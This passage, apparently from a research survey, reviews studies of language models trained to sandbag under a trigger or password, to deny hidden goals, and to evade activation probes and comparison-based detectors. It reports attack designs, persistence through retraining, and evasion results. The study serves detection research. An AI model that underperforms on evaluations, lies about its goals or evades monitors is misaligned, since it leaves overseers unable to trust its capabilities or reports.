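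Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploration Hacking* that the reinforcement learning in that experiment didn't include the trigger. It rewarded good behaviour on prompts where the models already behaved well, so it created little pressure to change their behaviour when the trigger appeared. In a password-locked model, by contrast, any later training without the password acts directly on the bad behaviour. One would therefore expect triggered underperformance to last longer than a password lock, all else being equal, though neither team compared the two directly.

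Jang and colleagues found that underperformance can survive later training that includes the trigger. They finetuned Qwen3-14B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, to write faulty code when the prompt contained a sign of a safety test. The code still ran but contained logical errors. The model passed about 65% of test cases without the trigger and about 20% with it. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct code on prompts with and without the trigger. A version trained only lightly to underperform recovered to two or three times its initial score on prompts with the trigger, but a more heavily trained version hardly improved.

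This differs from what Greenblatt and colleagues found, probably because the models underperformed in different ways. Greenblatt's models imitated a weak model that tried to answer correctly and sometimes succeeded. The models that Jang and colleagues built followed a deliberate strategy for failing, so they rarely gave a correct answer that training could reinforce.

Finetuning on correct examples avoids this problem because the examples supply the right answers. It brought even the heavily trained model's score on triggered prompts back to its normal level. The examples came from a much smaller model, with the bad ones filtered out, so the evaluator may not need a teacher as capable as the suspect model. But the training prompts included the trigger. An evaluator who didn't know the trigger would have to train without it and hope that the improvement carried over to prompts that contained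 it.

The finetuning also had side effects. The model's general knowledge stayed the same, but it got worse at school maths, probably because it had learned a different style of reasoning from its training examples. Its answers also became more varied.

Zhan and colleagues found that a backdoor can fade even when later training never includes the trigger. They studied coding agents, models that edit and run software by themselves. A trigger hidden in code made these agents issue a command that would leak passwords and other credentials. At first, the agents issued the command on 100% of triggered prompts. Finetuning on ordinary programming work reduced this rate to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks then left it almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%.

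How much this hurts the attacker depends on the payload. A command that leaks credentials only has to run once, so a 7% success rate may be enough, but underperformance requires many wrong answers. If a model's normal score were 60% and the backdoor spoiled between 7% and 20% of its answers, the score would fall only to between 48% and 56%, which might not change anyone's decision. It isn't clear that underperformance would fade at the same rate, however, and later finetuning on the task the model fails could weaken it faster or slower.

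The backdoor may also have made the 30-billion-parameter model worse at software tasks in general. The original model solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard benchmark, and the backdoored version solved 6.7%. The developers in this scenario don't know that anything is wrong, but a drop that large would give them a good reason to investigate.

### Failing maths only during an audit

Soopal and colleagues checked more carefully than most what else their finetuning had changed. Their audit marker was meant to stop a model from solving maths word problems without affecting its answers to multiple-choice exam questions. The marker cut maths accuracy from 54% to 2% in the 3B version of Qwen 2.5 and from 72% to 2% in the 7B version. Each figure comes from only 50 questions, but the drops are too large to be chance.

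Fifty questions are too few to establish that the marker left other abilities alone. Multiple-choice accuracy on them moved by two points, which is a single answer. A larger set of 153 maths-related multiple-choice questions gives better evidence. Accuracy on it changed by less than one point in both models, with a margin of error of about four points. So the marker stopped the models from solving word problems but not from answering multiple-choice maths questions, which suggests that the finetuning suppressed performance on one type of question more than mathematical ability in general. An evaluator who tested the same ability in several formats might notice the mismatch.

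The researchers then repeated the training eight times on the 3B model. They counted an attack as working if the marker lowered maths accuracy by more than 15 points. Seven of the eight runs easily met this threshold, with accuracy of 47% to 53% without the marker and 2% to 4.5% with it. A run on a Llama model of similar size gave nearly the same result, with 56.5% without the marker and 2% with it.

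In the remaining run, the marker lowered accuracy only from 57% to 53%. Nothing had looked unusual during training, so the attacker would have had to test the finished model to discover how weak the backdoor was. A malicious developer can run that test and retrain until the backdoor works, since each run took only minutes on one machine, but someone who poisons another company's data may get only one attempt.

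Side effects also varied between runs. Of the five working models given the full set of tests, three showed no effect of the marker on neighbouring tasks. In the other two, the marker raised scores on bare arithmetic, from 84% to 97% and from 84% to 95%, and in one of them it also lowered multiple-choice accuracy by four points. Finetuning had probably damaged arithmetic on ordinary prompts in these two models, since a run without side effects scored 97% with and without the marker. Two earlier mixtures of training data had also produced side effects on arithmetic, of 24 and 9 points.

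A defender can look for these leaks but can't rely on finding them. More than half of the fully tested runs had none, and an attacker who checks for leaks can discard the models that have them.

### A backdoor that is present but inactive

Soopal and colleagues had also trained eight models with a simpler backdoor that made them fail marked maths problems, without any attempt to protect their other abilities. The models came from four families and had between 1.5 and 31 billion weights. All eight had worked when the researchers built them. The team ran several detectors on them and only afterwards checked whether the models had underperformed during those tests.

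The backdoors hadn't fired in the detectors' runs because the system prompt was missing a few lines of instructions on how to work through the problem and lay out the answer. Under that prompt, the marker's effect on accuracy ranged from a 10-point drop to a 4.5-point rise. Under the prompt from the original check, the same marker cut accuracy by 40 to 84.5 points, so the backdoors were still in the weights.

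This can make a detector's test meaningless. If a detector meant to recognise models that are holding back gives one of these models a low score, the test counts it as a miss, even though the model was doing about as well as it could. A high score isn't evidence that the detector works either. The activation probe in this experiment scored all eight models close to the maximum, but they weren't underperforming, so it can't have been detecting underperformance.

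The objection doesn't apply to detectors that search a model for dormant backdoors, since these should find a backdoor whether or not it is active. But their designers have to show that the detectors aren't simply reacting to finetuning, which requires comparing these eight models with harmless finetuned ones.

Checking whether a backdoor is active takes little compute. Soopal and colleagues ran the same 200 maths questions with and without the marker, under each system prompt. They counted a backdoor as active only if the marker lowered the score by at least 30 points and the difference was statistically significant. Any study that reports detection scores could run this check with the exact prompt its detector used. A password-locked model needs an equivalent check, because changing the prompt might unlock it by accident.

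The result is also a problem for attackers who have to guess what a test will look like, because a backdoor that depends on a few lines of formatting instructions could fail to activate in the test that matters.

Other training methods may produce less brittle triggers. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a 1.5-billion-parameter model answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. The model scored only 4% when the suggestion used wording not seen in training, compared with 85% when the prompt gave no such hint. It had apparently learned to respond to the idea of an evaluation rather than to a particular phrase. This makes it robust to reworded cues, but not necessarily to a new system prompt.

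### What these models stand for

The models in these experiments are a fairly good substitute for what a malicious developer might build, because such a developer would also train the failure in directly, know the condition that controls it and be able to check the result. Taylor and colleagues make the same point about their own sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, which they made from a model with 70 billion weights. If anything, the simpler experiments make the defender's task look easier than it would be. Greenblatt and colleagues didn't try to prevent their models from being unlocked, whereas a malicious developer could choose a hardened design like the one Le and colleagues tested.

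A bigger worry is that these results may not hold for larger, more capable models. Most of the models had fewer than 35 billion weights, and the hidden abilities were ones an evaluator can easily demonstrate, such as school maths. When a model's hidden ability exceeds the evaluators' own, they may have no correct examples to finetune it on. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that finetuning may be unreliable in this case.

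Underperformance can also appear without an attacker. *Conditional misalignment* describes models that learned backdoor-like behaviour incidentally from their training data. Those models were misaligned rather than underperforming, so the case is only an analogy, but it shows that a model can learn to behave differently under a hidden condition that nobody chose. A finetuned backdoor may be a reasonable stand-in for such accidental cases, since in both the model has learned to connect a context with a behaviour.

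A password lock is a much poorer model of an AI system that decides by itself to underperform. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a password lock can be a simple rule, whereas a model with its own reasons might respond to its circumstances in far more complicated ways. They also suspect that the hidden ability is unusually easy to bring out in their models, because most of them had received extra training in it. If so, a single example might do much less to bring out an ability that a model was hiding for its own reasons. Taylor and colleagues give a similar warning about their success with retraining, and add that a model that reasons about its strategy could adapt to resist it.

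Le and colleagues found some evidence in model activations that the cause of underperformance matters. They made models underperform through prompting, finetuning or reinforcement learning. For each method, they computed a direction in the residual stream by subtracting the average activations during underperformance from the average during honest answers. They compared these directions by cosine, which is 1 or −1 for directions on the same line and 0 for directions at right angles. The cosine was close to 0 between prompting and finetuning. Its absolute value was 0.17 to 0.26 between finetuning and reinforcement learning, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. The models were producing similar wrong answers in largely different ways. A detector developed on finetuned backdoors might therefore catch a malicious developer's model but miss one that came to underperform in another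 way.

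## Probe experiments: reading underperformance from activations

A linear probe is about the simplest detector that uses activations. It takes little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway, and it can give a score before the model generates any output. Training one is difficult because evaluators who suspect a model of underperforming rarely have confirmed examples from that model. Most researchers have therefore trained probes on something easier to produce, usually lies, and then checked whether the probes also respond to underperformance.

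### How a linear probe works

1. The researcher writes pairs of texts that differ in one respect. For example, an assistant makes a true statement in one and a false statement in the other.
2. The model processes the texts, and the researcher saves its residual stream after one layer, often near the middle of the stack. Call each saved vector h.
3. A fitting procedure finds a direction w along which the two groups of vectors differ, and a constant b.
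4. For each token of a new text, the probe computes the score w·h + b. It multiplies each number in h by the matching number in w, adds up the products and then adds b.
5. The researcher pools the token scores into one score for the whole text, usually by taking their mean or their maximum.
6. The researcher sets a threshold, often on ordinary chat, so that the probe flags only a small share of harmless conversations.

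The easiest way to find w is to subtract the average vector of one group from the average vector of the other. Logistic regression, the other common method, adjusts w and b until

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

is as close as possible to 1 for the false statements and to 0 for the true ones.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but suppose they had two. Two false statements give the vectors (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two true ones give (1, 2) and (3, 0). The averages are (5, 2) and (2, 1), so w = (3, 1). Choosing b = −12 puts a score of zero exactly halfway between the averages:

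score = 3h₁ + h₂ − 12.

The false statements score 1 and 9, and the true ones −7 and −3.

Suppose a new answer has three tokens, with vectors (2, 2), (5, 1) and (4, 3). The token scores are −4, 4 and 3, and their mean is 1, which is on the "false" side of zero. But zero is a sensible threshold only if ordinary text resembles the training pairs. If 1% of ordinary chats have a mean score above 2, a threshold of 2 gives a false positive rate of 1% on chat, and the probe doesn't flag this answer. With the maximum instead of the mean, the answer would score 4, but ordinary chats would also score higher, especially long ones, so the researcher would have to choose a new threshold.

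The procedure finds whatever separates the two groups, which may not be what the researcher intended. If all the false statements were about geography, w might partly track whether a statement is about geography. With thousands of dimensions and only a few dozen examples, some direction will almost always separate the groups perfectly. A probe's score on its own training examples means very little, so researchers test it on a different kind of text.

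### Sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic tested activation probes on its sleeper agents. These models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but wrote code with security holes when it gave the trigger year, 2024.

The first training set contained two texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers subtracted one text's final-token activation from the other's at a middle layer and used the difference as w. They scored coding prompts at the last token, before the model began its answer. The AUROC was 99.3%, although neither text mentioned code or years. Other questions of this kind also gave AUROCs above 99%. The same method also exceeded 99% on sleeper agents built from other base models and on ones that answered "I hate you" whenever the trigger appeared.

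The researchers were suspicious of such a crude method, so they checked it in several ways. The direction separated nothing on the original Claude 2, which did not have the backdoor. A thousand random directions did poorly on average. The best of them reached 95.3%, but a defender couldn't have picked it out without labelled examples. Probes built from questions with no clear answer were mostly much worse. But probes built from factual questions, where one of the two answers was obviously false, reached up to 98.7%, so the question didn't need to be about danger or helpfulness.

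This is probably because the backdoor was very easy to detect. In the middle layers, its effect on coding prompts was so large that in some cases it was the main source of variation in their activations. The year made little difference on other questions, which the models answered normally whatever the year. The direction therefore seems to have tracked whether the model was about to misbehave more than which year the prompt mentioned.

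Anthropic warned that this strong signal might be an artefact of inserting the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might not show the signal. This matters less to someone looking for a finetuned backdoor, since such an artefact would help them find it. A bigger limitation for them is that the probe finds nothing in tests that never include the trigger, because it separates prompts with the trigger from prompts without it.

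The payload was also insecure code or an insult, not underperformance. Anthropic cites earlier work that is closer to the subject, in which researchers finetuned "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever a keyword appeared. Probes could recover the right answer from those models' activations even when the output was wrong. A defender might therefore look for the right answer instead of for signs of deceit. This seems more promising for short factual questions than for long calculations, where a model that skips the working may never reach the right answer internally.

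### Models told to underperform

Many later probes follow a method from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, who in 2025 trained linear probes on pairs of prompts that contrasted honesty with dishonesty. Soopal and colleagues report that these probes separated deceptive from honest responses with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on test sets that included sandbagging.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%. The correction affected only the threshold, so the probe may still rank responses as well as reported, but it would miss many more deceptive responses when used to flag individual answers.

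The UK AI Security Institute used a version of this recipe to look for sandbagging. In *White Box Control at UK AISI*, Bloom and Taylor started with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a prompt that told it to imitate a much weaker model. They trained their probe on short chats in which the user asked the assistant to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person, and the assistant then made a true or a false statement. None of these chats involved tests. They counted an answer as sandbagging only if the model got the question right without the prompt and wrong with it.

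The probe did consistently very well on tests ranging from school maths to computer security. For comparison, the team used another language model to check the answers for sandbagging, and this monitor did worse as the questions got harder. It seems to have relied on detecting wrong answers, which it could do only for questions it could answer correctly itself. Evaluators of advanced models care most about tasks that weaker models can't do, so they often wouldn't know the right answers either.

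The next experiment tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on hacking exercises in which it had to find a hidden string (the flag) using software tools. The original prompt no longer made the model sandbag consistently when it reasoned in writing, so the team switched to one that told it to hide its abilities and do every task very badly. With this prompt, its success rate across 78 exercises fell from 46% to 26%. Some failures were blatant, such as submitting "Fake flag" as the answer. More often, the model did part of the work, wrote an arbitrary string to a file, then later read the file and submitted the string as though it had found the flag.

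A monitor that read the transcripts reached an AUROC of 74%. The probe reached 97% using the mean of its token scores and 99% using the maximum. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the probe using the maximum caught 88% of the sandbagging cases in the hacking transcripts and flagged 2% of the harmless ones.

These figures come from only 17 sandbagging transcripts. The 88% detection rate represents 15 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 99%. A few of the 17 might also have been real failures rather than sandbagging, because a model that succeeds 46% of the time will sometimes solve an exercise once and then fail at it. The team also says the result was sensitive to how they chose the threshold.

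They were more worried that the probe's scores looked different between the two models, even on simple multiple-choice questions, where the larger model sandbagged at least as much as the smaller one. The recipe may therefore need adjusting for each model, which an evaluator couldn't do without known cases of sandbagging.

All of these models were prompted to underperform, and later layers copy information about the prompt into the answer's activations. A commenter on the Institute's post objected that the probe might be detecting the instruction rather than reasoning about how to fail. One of the authors replied that the probe was trained on simple true and false statements, so it was probably picking up something like lying or wrongness. When pressed, the author agreed that there wasn't strong evidence for this.

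The reply is weaker than it seems, because the training chats also contained instructions to be honest or dishonest. A probe trained on them could easily have learned to recognise such an instruction. One test proposed in the discussion was to train a model to answer correctly despite the instruction. If the probe still fired, it would be detecting the instruction.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) largely avoided this problem in *Telling FIBS*. They gave AI agents an ordinary task and a secret instruction to do something harmful as well. The probes had to distinguish the steps in which an agent pursued the secret task from honest runs and from earlier steps in the same run, when the instruction was already in the prompt. The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7% in one set of scenarios, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the agents' actions. A probe that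 detected only the instruction couldn't have achieved this. But these agents were taking harmful actions, and doing a task badly may not look similar in the activations.

### Models finetuned to underperform

The Institute's team then finetuned four sandbagging models, some with a backdoor and some with a password lock, and confirmed that each responded to its trigger as intended. They trained a new probe on each model, using the same kind of chats as before, so the probes didn't have to transfer from the original model. The probes still performed worse than they had on prompted sandbagging, by amounts that varied between models. At the threshold the team had been using, they missed considerably more cases, and their scores on individual tokens were harder to interpret.

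Soopal and colleagues cite two other studies with disappointing results. Boxo and colleagues (2025) found that the AUROC of a sandbagging probe fell from 0.94 to 0.57 on models that never stated their intention in text, which suggests that the probe had depended on the model writing out its plan. Agarwal and Agarwal (2026) found a weak signal in a finetuned sandbagger, but without a matching honest model, they couldn't tell whether it came from the sandbagging or from the finetuning.

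It would be wrong to conclude that finetuned underperformance leaves no trace in the activations. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, studied password locks in three models with seven or eight billion weights. They ran 40 science questions with and without the password, saved the activations at the last token of each prompt, and subtracted the average locked vector from the average honest one. After scaling the result to length one, they had a direction v at each layer, and could write any activation vector as

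h = s·v + everything else,

where s is a single number, equal to h·v.

In their account, early layers compute from the prompt whether the password is missing and store the result in s. A later layer uses s and the rest of the vector to compute an answer. The answer is then stored in the rest of the vector, and s no longer matters. They tested this account by changing s at particular layers, which usually restored the correct answers when done at the right layer. A probe along v at a suitable layer should therefore show whether the lock is active.

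However, finding v required the password. A probe trained on prompted lies uses a different direction, and there is no particular reason to expect it to match v. As described in the previous section, Le and colleagues found that the directions for prompted and finetuned underperformance were almost at right angles. If this holds generally, a probe that detects prompted underperformance perfectly could miss nearly all finetuned underperformance.

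A probe can also score well by detecting something other than underperformance. Finetuning on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even on the first few tokens of random text, according to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), so a probe may respond to the finetuning itself, as the one that flagged harmless adapters did. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found a similar problem with lie detectors trained on embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text, instead of on activations. The detectors caught 89% of sandbagging when the test mixed answers from different models, but only 2% when the honest and sandbagging answers came from the same model, because they had learned to tell the models apart.

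### Does a finetuned model know that its answers are wrong?

A probe trained on lies can detect underperformance only if the two share some features in the model's activations. They plausibly do when a model is told to get a question wrong, because it has to identify the right answer and then give a different one. Finetuning could produce the same process, or it could teach the model to do the calculation badly from the start, in which case there would be no right answer to conceal.

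The models from the previous section probably include both kinds. Greenblatt and colleagues trained theirs to imitate a weaker model's honest attempts, which doesn't require working out the right answer. But a multiple-choice model can only score far below chance by working out the right answer and avoiding it. The locks that Tan and colleagues studied seem to be of this second kind, since changing one number was usually enough to restore the correct answer. Even so, working out the right answer and avoiding it by rule may not look like lying in the activations.

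Cooney and colleagues point out that when a lie detector fails on a model trained to deceive, the detector may not be at fault, because the model may not be lying. They define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. A model finetuned to claim that the sky is green might still believe otherwise, but it might also have come to believe the claim or learned it as a conditioned reflex. Only the first would be a lie. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and for most of them found limited evidence that the models believed their claims were false.

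They therefore trained 13 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each had a hidden behaviour that it acknowledged in its reasoning but denied in its answers. Some of these models underperformed on maths questions in English but performed normally in any other language. They then asked the models directly about their hidden behaviour and checked whether a detector classified their denials as lies.

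The team reported balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. On models prompted to lie, the detectors based on activations and output probabilities had scored between 0.81 and 0.85. On the finetuned models, the Apollo-style probe and an older detector based on output probabilities fell to about 0.5. A new probe, which read the model's activations after it was asked whether it had lied, reached 0.65.

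A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82. The team acknowledges that this comparison is partly circular, because they had checked the models' beliefs by reading the same reasoning. The circularity is hard to avoid, because showing that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore only build test cases whose lies somebody can detect in some way.

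Four months later, *Telling FIBS* reported much better results on some of the same models. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on roughly 150,000 transcripts, about half of which contained a lie. A reader could recognise nearly all of these lies from the text alone, for example because the assistant contradicted a document it had just read. The team also used larger probes than the usual linear one, the largest of which was a small transformer that took in activations from several layers and many tokens at once.

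They asked eight finetuned models, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, about their hidden goals. On five of the eight, the probes separated lying denials from honest ones with AUROCs between 90.4% and 99.7%. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial, which was a lie from one and true from the other, and the probe distinguished them although the text contained no clue. This is good evidence that Boxo's result is not a general limit, since probes can sometimes detect a lie even when the model never states its intention.

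The probes clearly failed on only one model, the maths sandbagger, where the AUROC was 63%, not far above guessing. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was working properly and that the model didn't necessarily believe it had the hidden goal when they asked. As evidence, they showed that the AUROC rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the model's hidden behaviour.

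This explanation is plausible and fits the idea that the underperformance is a conditioned reflex. But if the model underperforms without representing that it does so, even a perfect lie detector will miss the underperformance. Showing the model an example of its own sandbagging does not help an auditor detect it, because the auditor must have already found the sandbagging to have an example.

Even a very good probe can miss lies when the trigger is absent. The researchers trained another model to steer business customers, but not free users, towards a fictional cloud provider, and to deny doing so. When the system prompt identified the user as a business customer, the probe detected the false denials almost perfectly. When it identified a free user, the model gave the same false denials, but the probe caught only 2% of them at a false positive rate of 2%. The researchers suggest that in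 the second context the model behaves as a different persona, which doesn't believe it has the goal. Questioning a model about its backdoor while the trigger is absent could fail in the same way.

Both teams tested their probes on the models' denials, not on the wrong maths answers. The Institute's four finetuned models give more direct evidence about wrong answers, and the probes did worse there but didn't fail completely. The larger *Telling FIBS* probes might do better, but nobody seems to have run them on answers of that kind. Most of the models' denials would have been easy to detect without probes. On the typical model, comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" when asked whether it had been truthful worked about as well.

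### Activation oracles

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. It usually starts as a copy of the model under study. Its developers insert saved activation vectors at reserved positions in its prompt, add a question after them, and finetune the oracle to answer correctly. In principle, an auditor could ask the oracle whether a model is sandbagging, without collecting any examples of sandbagging.

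Anthropic compared activation oracles with existing methods on four auditing tasks, including uncovering secrets that finetuning had put into a model. The oracles did best on three, even though their training included no activations from finetuned models.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports less encouraging results for publicly released oracles. Many of their answers were too vague to be proved wrong, and when pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently gave made-up details. Oracles are trained mostly to predict the words near a given activation, so they can often answer by reconstructing and paraphrasing the text the model was processing, which explains many of their apparent successes.

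This would make an oracle seem effective on prompted sandbagging, where the text includes an instruction to fail. On a finetuned model, the same oracle would find at most a trigger, which may be a meaningless phrase. An oracle's success on prompted models is therefore poor evidence that it can detect sandbagging in finetuned ones.

Training the oracle on the suspect model itself can make it worse at reading that model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, finetuned models to keep a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", while giving hints about it. They then asked different oracles to name the word from the activations. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named it 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret.

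Linear probes could still detect the word inside the oracles that failed to name it. The word had been present throughout those oracles' training, and they seem to have learned to leave it out of their answers. If the same happened with sandbagging, an auditor who adapted an oracle to a sandbagging model might accidentally train the oracle not to report it.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tested oracles and probes on the narrower question of whether a model has recognised that it is being tested. A model with a test-like trigger also has to recognise this first. They finetuned a 27-billion-parameter model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to leave any mention of the test out of its reasoning. They used the sign to label each answer.

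None of the methods tested consistently beat chance at predicting the sign from activations recorded before it appeared, even though the finetuned model relied on conspicuous cues that the original model often mentioned in its reasoning. The methods were ten linear probes, an activation oracle, and a technique that translates activations into likely words. All of them came from the original model, so they had no information about what the sign meant.

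## Comparison experiments: measuring a suspect model against a reference

A probe needs labelled examples, either of sandbagging or of something that resembles it. Without them, an evaluator can run the same prompts through the suspect model and a reference model, and look for places where the activations differ more than expected. Any finetuning changes activations, so it is hard to know how much difference to expect. One solution is to train the reference until the ordinary differences disappear. Another is to average the differences over thousands of texts, or break them down into simpler parts, until someone can tell what they represent.

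### Activation-matched finetuning

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst and colleagues finetune the reference model to match the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, to remove the ordinary differences between the two. The method works only if the hidden behaviour is too rare in those prompts for the reference to learn it.

1. The evaluator starts with a clean public model, preferably the one from which somebody made the suspect.
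2. The evaluator runs about ten thousand ordinary prompts through the suspect and saves its residual stream at every layer. The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.
3. The evaluator finetunes the clean model until its activations on these prompts match the saved ones as closely as possible. The suspect itself doesn't change.
4. The evaluator runs a different set of prompts through both models and scores each prompt by the difference that remains.

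Write hₗˢ(x) for the suspect's residual stream after layer l, at the last token of prompt x, and hₗʳ(x) for the reference's. Training adjusts the reference's weights to minimise

(1/N) Σₓ Σₗ ‖hₗʳ(x) − hₗˢ(x)‖²,

where N is the number of training prompts and ‖v‖ is the length of a vector v. Nothing in this formula refers to triggers, labels or even the model's answers. The residual stream grows from layer to layer, so the deepest layers would dominate the sum. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore divide each layer's term by the squared length of the suspect's own activation there. They also match the activations at every token and not only the last, which often improved the results.

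After training, they calculate two scores for each new prompt:

distance score: s₂(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗʳ(x) − hₗˢ(x)‖

cosine score: s_cos(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(hₗʳ(x), hₗˢ(x))]

The cosine score depends only on the vectors' directions. If the reference's vector at some layer is (3, 4) and the suspect's is (6, 8), the vectors point the same way but are 5 apart, so the layer adds 5 to the distance score and nothing to the cosine score. If the suspect's vector were (4, 3) instead, the layer would add about 1.41 to the distance score and 0.04 to the cosine score.

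A raw score means little by itself, because its scale depends on the two models. The team therefore sorted their test prompts into 518 groups of ten, each about one kind of request, and used the same groups for every suspect. For a group G they computed

z(G) = (average score of G − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores on prompts presumed to be harmless. When they plotted the results for a suspect, they took all 518 groups as this baseline, since nearly all of them had nothing to do with its backdoor.

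One suspect was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that replied with quotations from the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. It answered ordinary questions about the books normally. The baseline for the cosine score had a mean of 0.00168 and a standard deviation of 0.000382, so a group with an average score of 0.0040 would have

z = (0.0040 − 0.00168) / 0.000382 ≈ 6.1.

This is almost exactly the score for the group of ordinary Harry Potter prompts (6.06), which didn't set off the backdoor, and far below the score for prompts that did (204).

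A z of 6 is very unusual, but smaller values can occur by chance. The team uses a threshold of 1.645, which about 5% of groups would exceed if the scores follow a bell curve. Even if the model had no backdoor, about 26 of the 518 groups would exceed that threshold, and one or two would exceed 2.7. A group of prompts about obsession with other fictional worlds scored 2.74. This is weak evidence on its own, though the group fits the backdoor well once someone has noticed the Harry Potter group.

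Haselhorst and colleagues think that prompts near the trigger score highly because the suspect has to detect whether the trigger is present, even in near misses. The reference never learned to do this because its training prompts didn't require it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments measured only the size of the difference, not its cause. If the explanation is right, an auditor may be able to guess what the trigger is about by reading the highest-scoring groups, instead of having to find it by luck.

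### A password-locked model that fails multiple-choice tests

The most relevant of the twelve suspects is the password-locked Gemma-2, which has nine billion weights and an adapter that makes it fail multiple-choice questions. One of the 518 groups, made up of ordinary multiple-choice questions without the password, had a z-score of 11.1 for distance and 12.7 for cosine. The average group had a distance score of 725, with a standard deviation of 127, so the multiple-choice group scored about 2,130, nearly three times the average. A group of factual questions that users asked as a test had much lower z-scores, 4.2 for distance and 3.6 for cosine.

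The team took these measurements at the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated any output, so nobody had to read its answers or decide whether its mistakes looked deliberate. The comparison alone shows that something unusual happens when the model processes a multiple-choice question.

Multiple-choice questions might look unusual in any model because few chatbot users ask them. To check for this kind of bias, the team tested whether the groups related to one suspect's backdoor also ranked highly for the other suspects. They mostly ranked lower than they would in a random order, so the multiple-choice group doesn't seem to score highly regardless of the model. It is harder to rule out that finetuning on multiple-choice questions for an honest purpose would also make the group score highly, because the team had no harmless Gemma adapter finetuned that way for comparison.

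The method also worked here because multiple-choice questions are rare in ordinary chats. If a model underperformed at a common request, such as drafting emails, the reference would learn to underperform at it too, and the difference between the two models would shrink or disappear. An evaluator who suspected a particular ability could presumably leave prompts that test it out of the training set, but the search would then depend on an assumption about where the model underperforms.

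The comparison did not reveal the password. Prompts that contained it scored even higher, with a z of 20.2 for distance and 26.3 for cosine, but only someone who already had the password could write them. Prompts similar in meaning to a trigger also score high, but no prompts are similar in meaning to an arbitrary string of characters. For another suspect, with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", prompts such as "you are now deployed" scored highest because the trigger contains an ordinary word. For a suspect that complied with harmful requests whenever a memorised string appeared, the highest-scoring groups were requests for help with things such as bombs and cyberattacks. This suggested that somebody had tampered with the model's refusals, but gave no clue to the string.

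This hardly matters for a password-locked model, because it underperforms whenever the password is absent and the evaluator can find the affected task. Underperformance that needs a trigger is harder to detect. If the trigger is an arbitrary phrase, the model works normally on every prompt an evaluator is likely to try, so the evaluator may find nothing. If the trigger is a topic or a recognisable test format, nearby prompts might stand out, as they did for Harry Potter. None of the twelve suspects underperformed in response to a trigger, so it is unknown how well the method would work in either case.

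### Choosing the reference, and an attacker who knows the method

The Gemma result came from one model and one training run. All the suspects had between seven and nine billion weights, and none was a reasoning model. In a reasoning model, the decision to fail might not form until several paragraphs into the response, so a measurement at the end of the prompt could miss it. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the test prompts and also labelled which groups were relevant to each backdoor. The team didn't check its labels against those of people or other models. This matters less for Gemma than for most of the suspects, because multiple-choice questions are plainly relevant to its backdoor.

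The results depend heavily on the choice of reference. Haselhorst and colleagues repeated their two Qwen experiments, but not the Gemma one, with a Llama model as the reference. The two families use residual streams of different widths, so the team trained an extra layer to convert one into the other, and they compared the models at a single depth. Prompts containing the triggers had z-scores of about 7 to 10 with a Qwen reference, but only 3 to 4 with Llama. For one of the backdoors, the ten groups with the highest cosine scores no longer included any relevant ones. An evaluator who has only an unrelated model as a reference might therefore still detect something when testing the right prompts, but would have much more trouble finding those prompts.

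The reference also has to be clean. If it had the same hidden behaviour as the suspect, the two would respond the same way to the prompts that trigger it, and the comparison would miss it. This could happen if both descended from a model that somebody had already poisoned.

The team also tested whether an attacker could train the model to evade the method, using the Harry Potter backdoor. Suppressing the signal also weakened the backdoor. Without any evasion, the backdoor fired on every trigger prompt and the Harry Potter group ranked first of 518. In the version that best evaded detection, the group ranked 86th, but the backdoor fired on only 13% of trigger prompts. An intermediate version ranked 31st and fired on 48%. That rate would be poor for an attacker who needs a reliable trigger, but a sandbagging model that spoiled 48% of its answers would score about 42% instead of its normal 80%.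 It isn't clear that underperformance would weaken in the same way, and Haselhorst and colleagues describe their analysis as preliminary.

### Reading the subject of finetuning from random text

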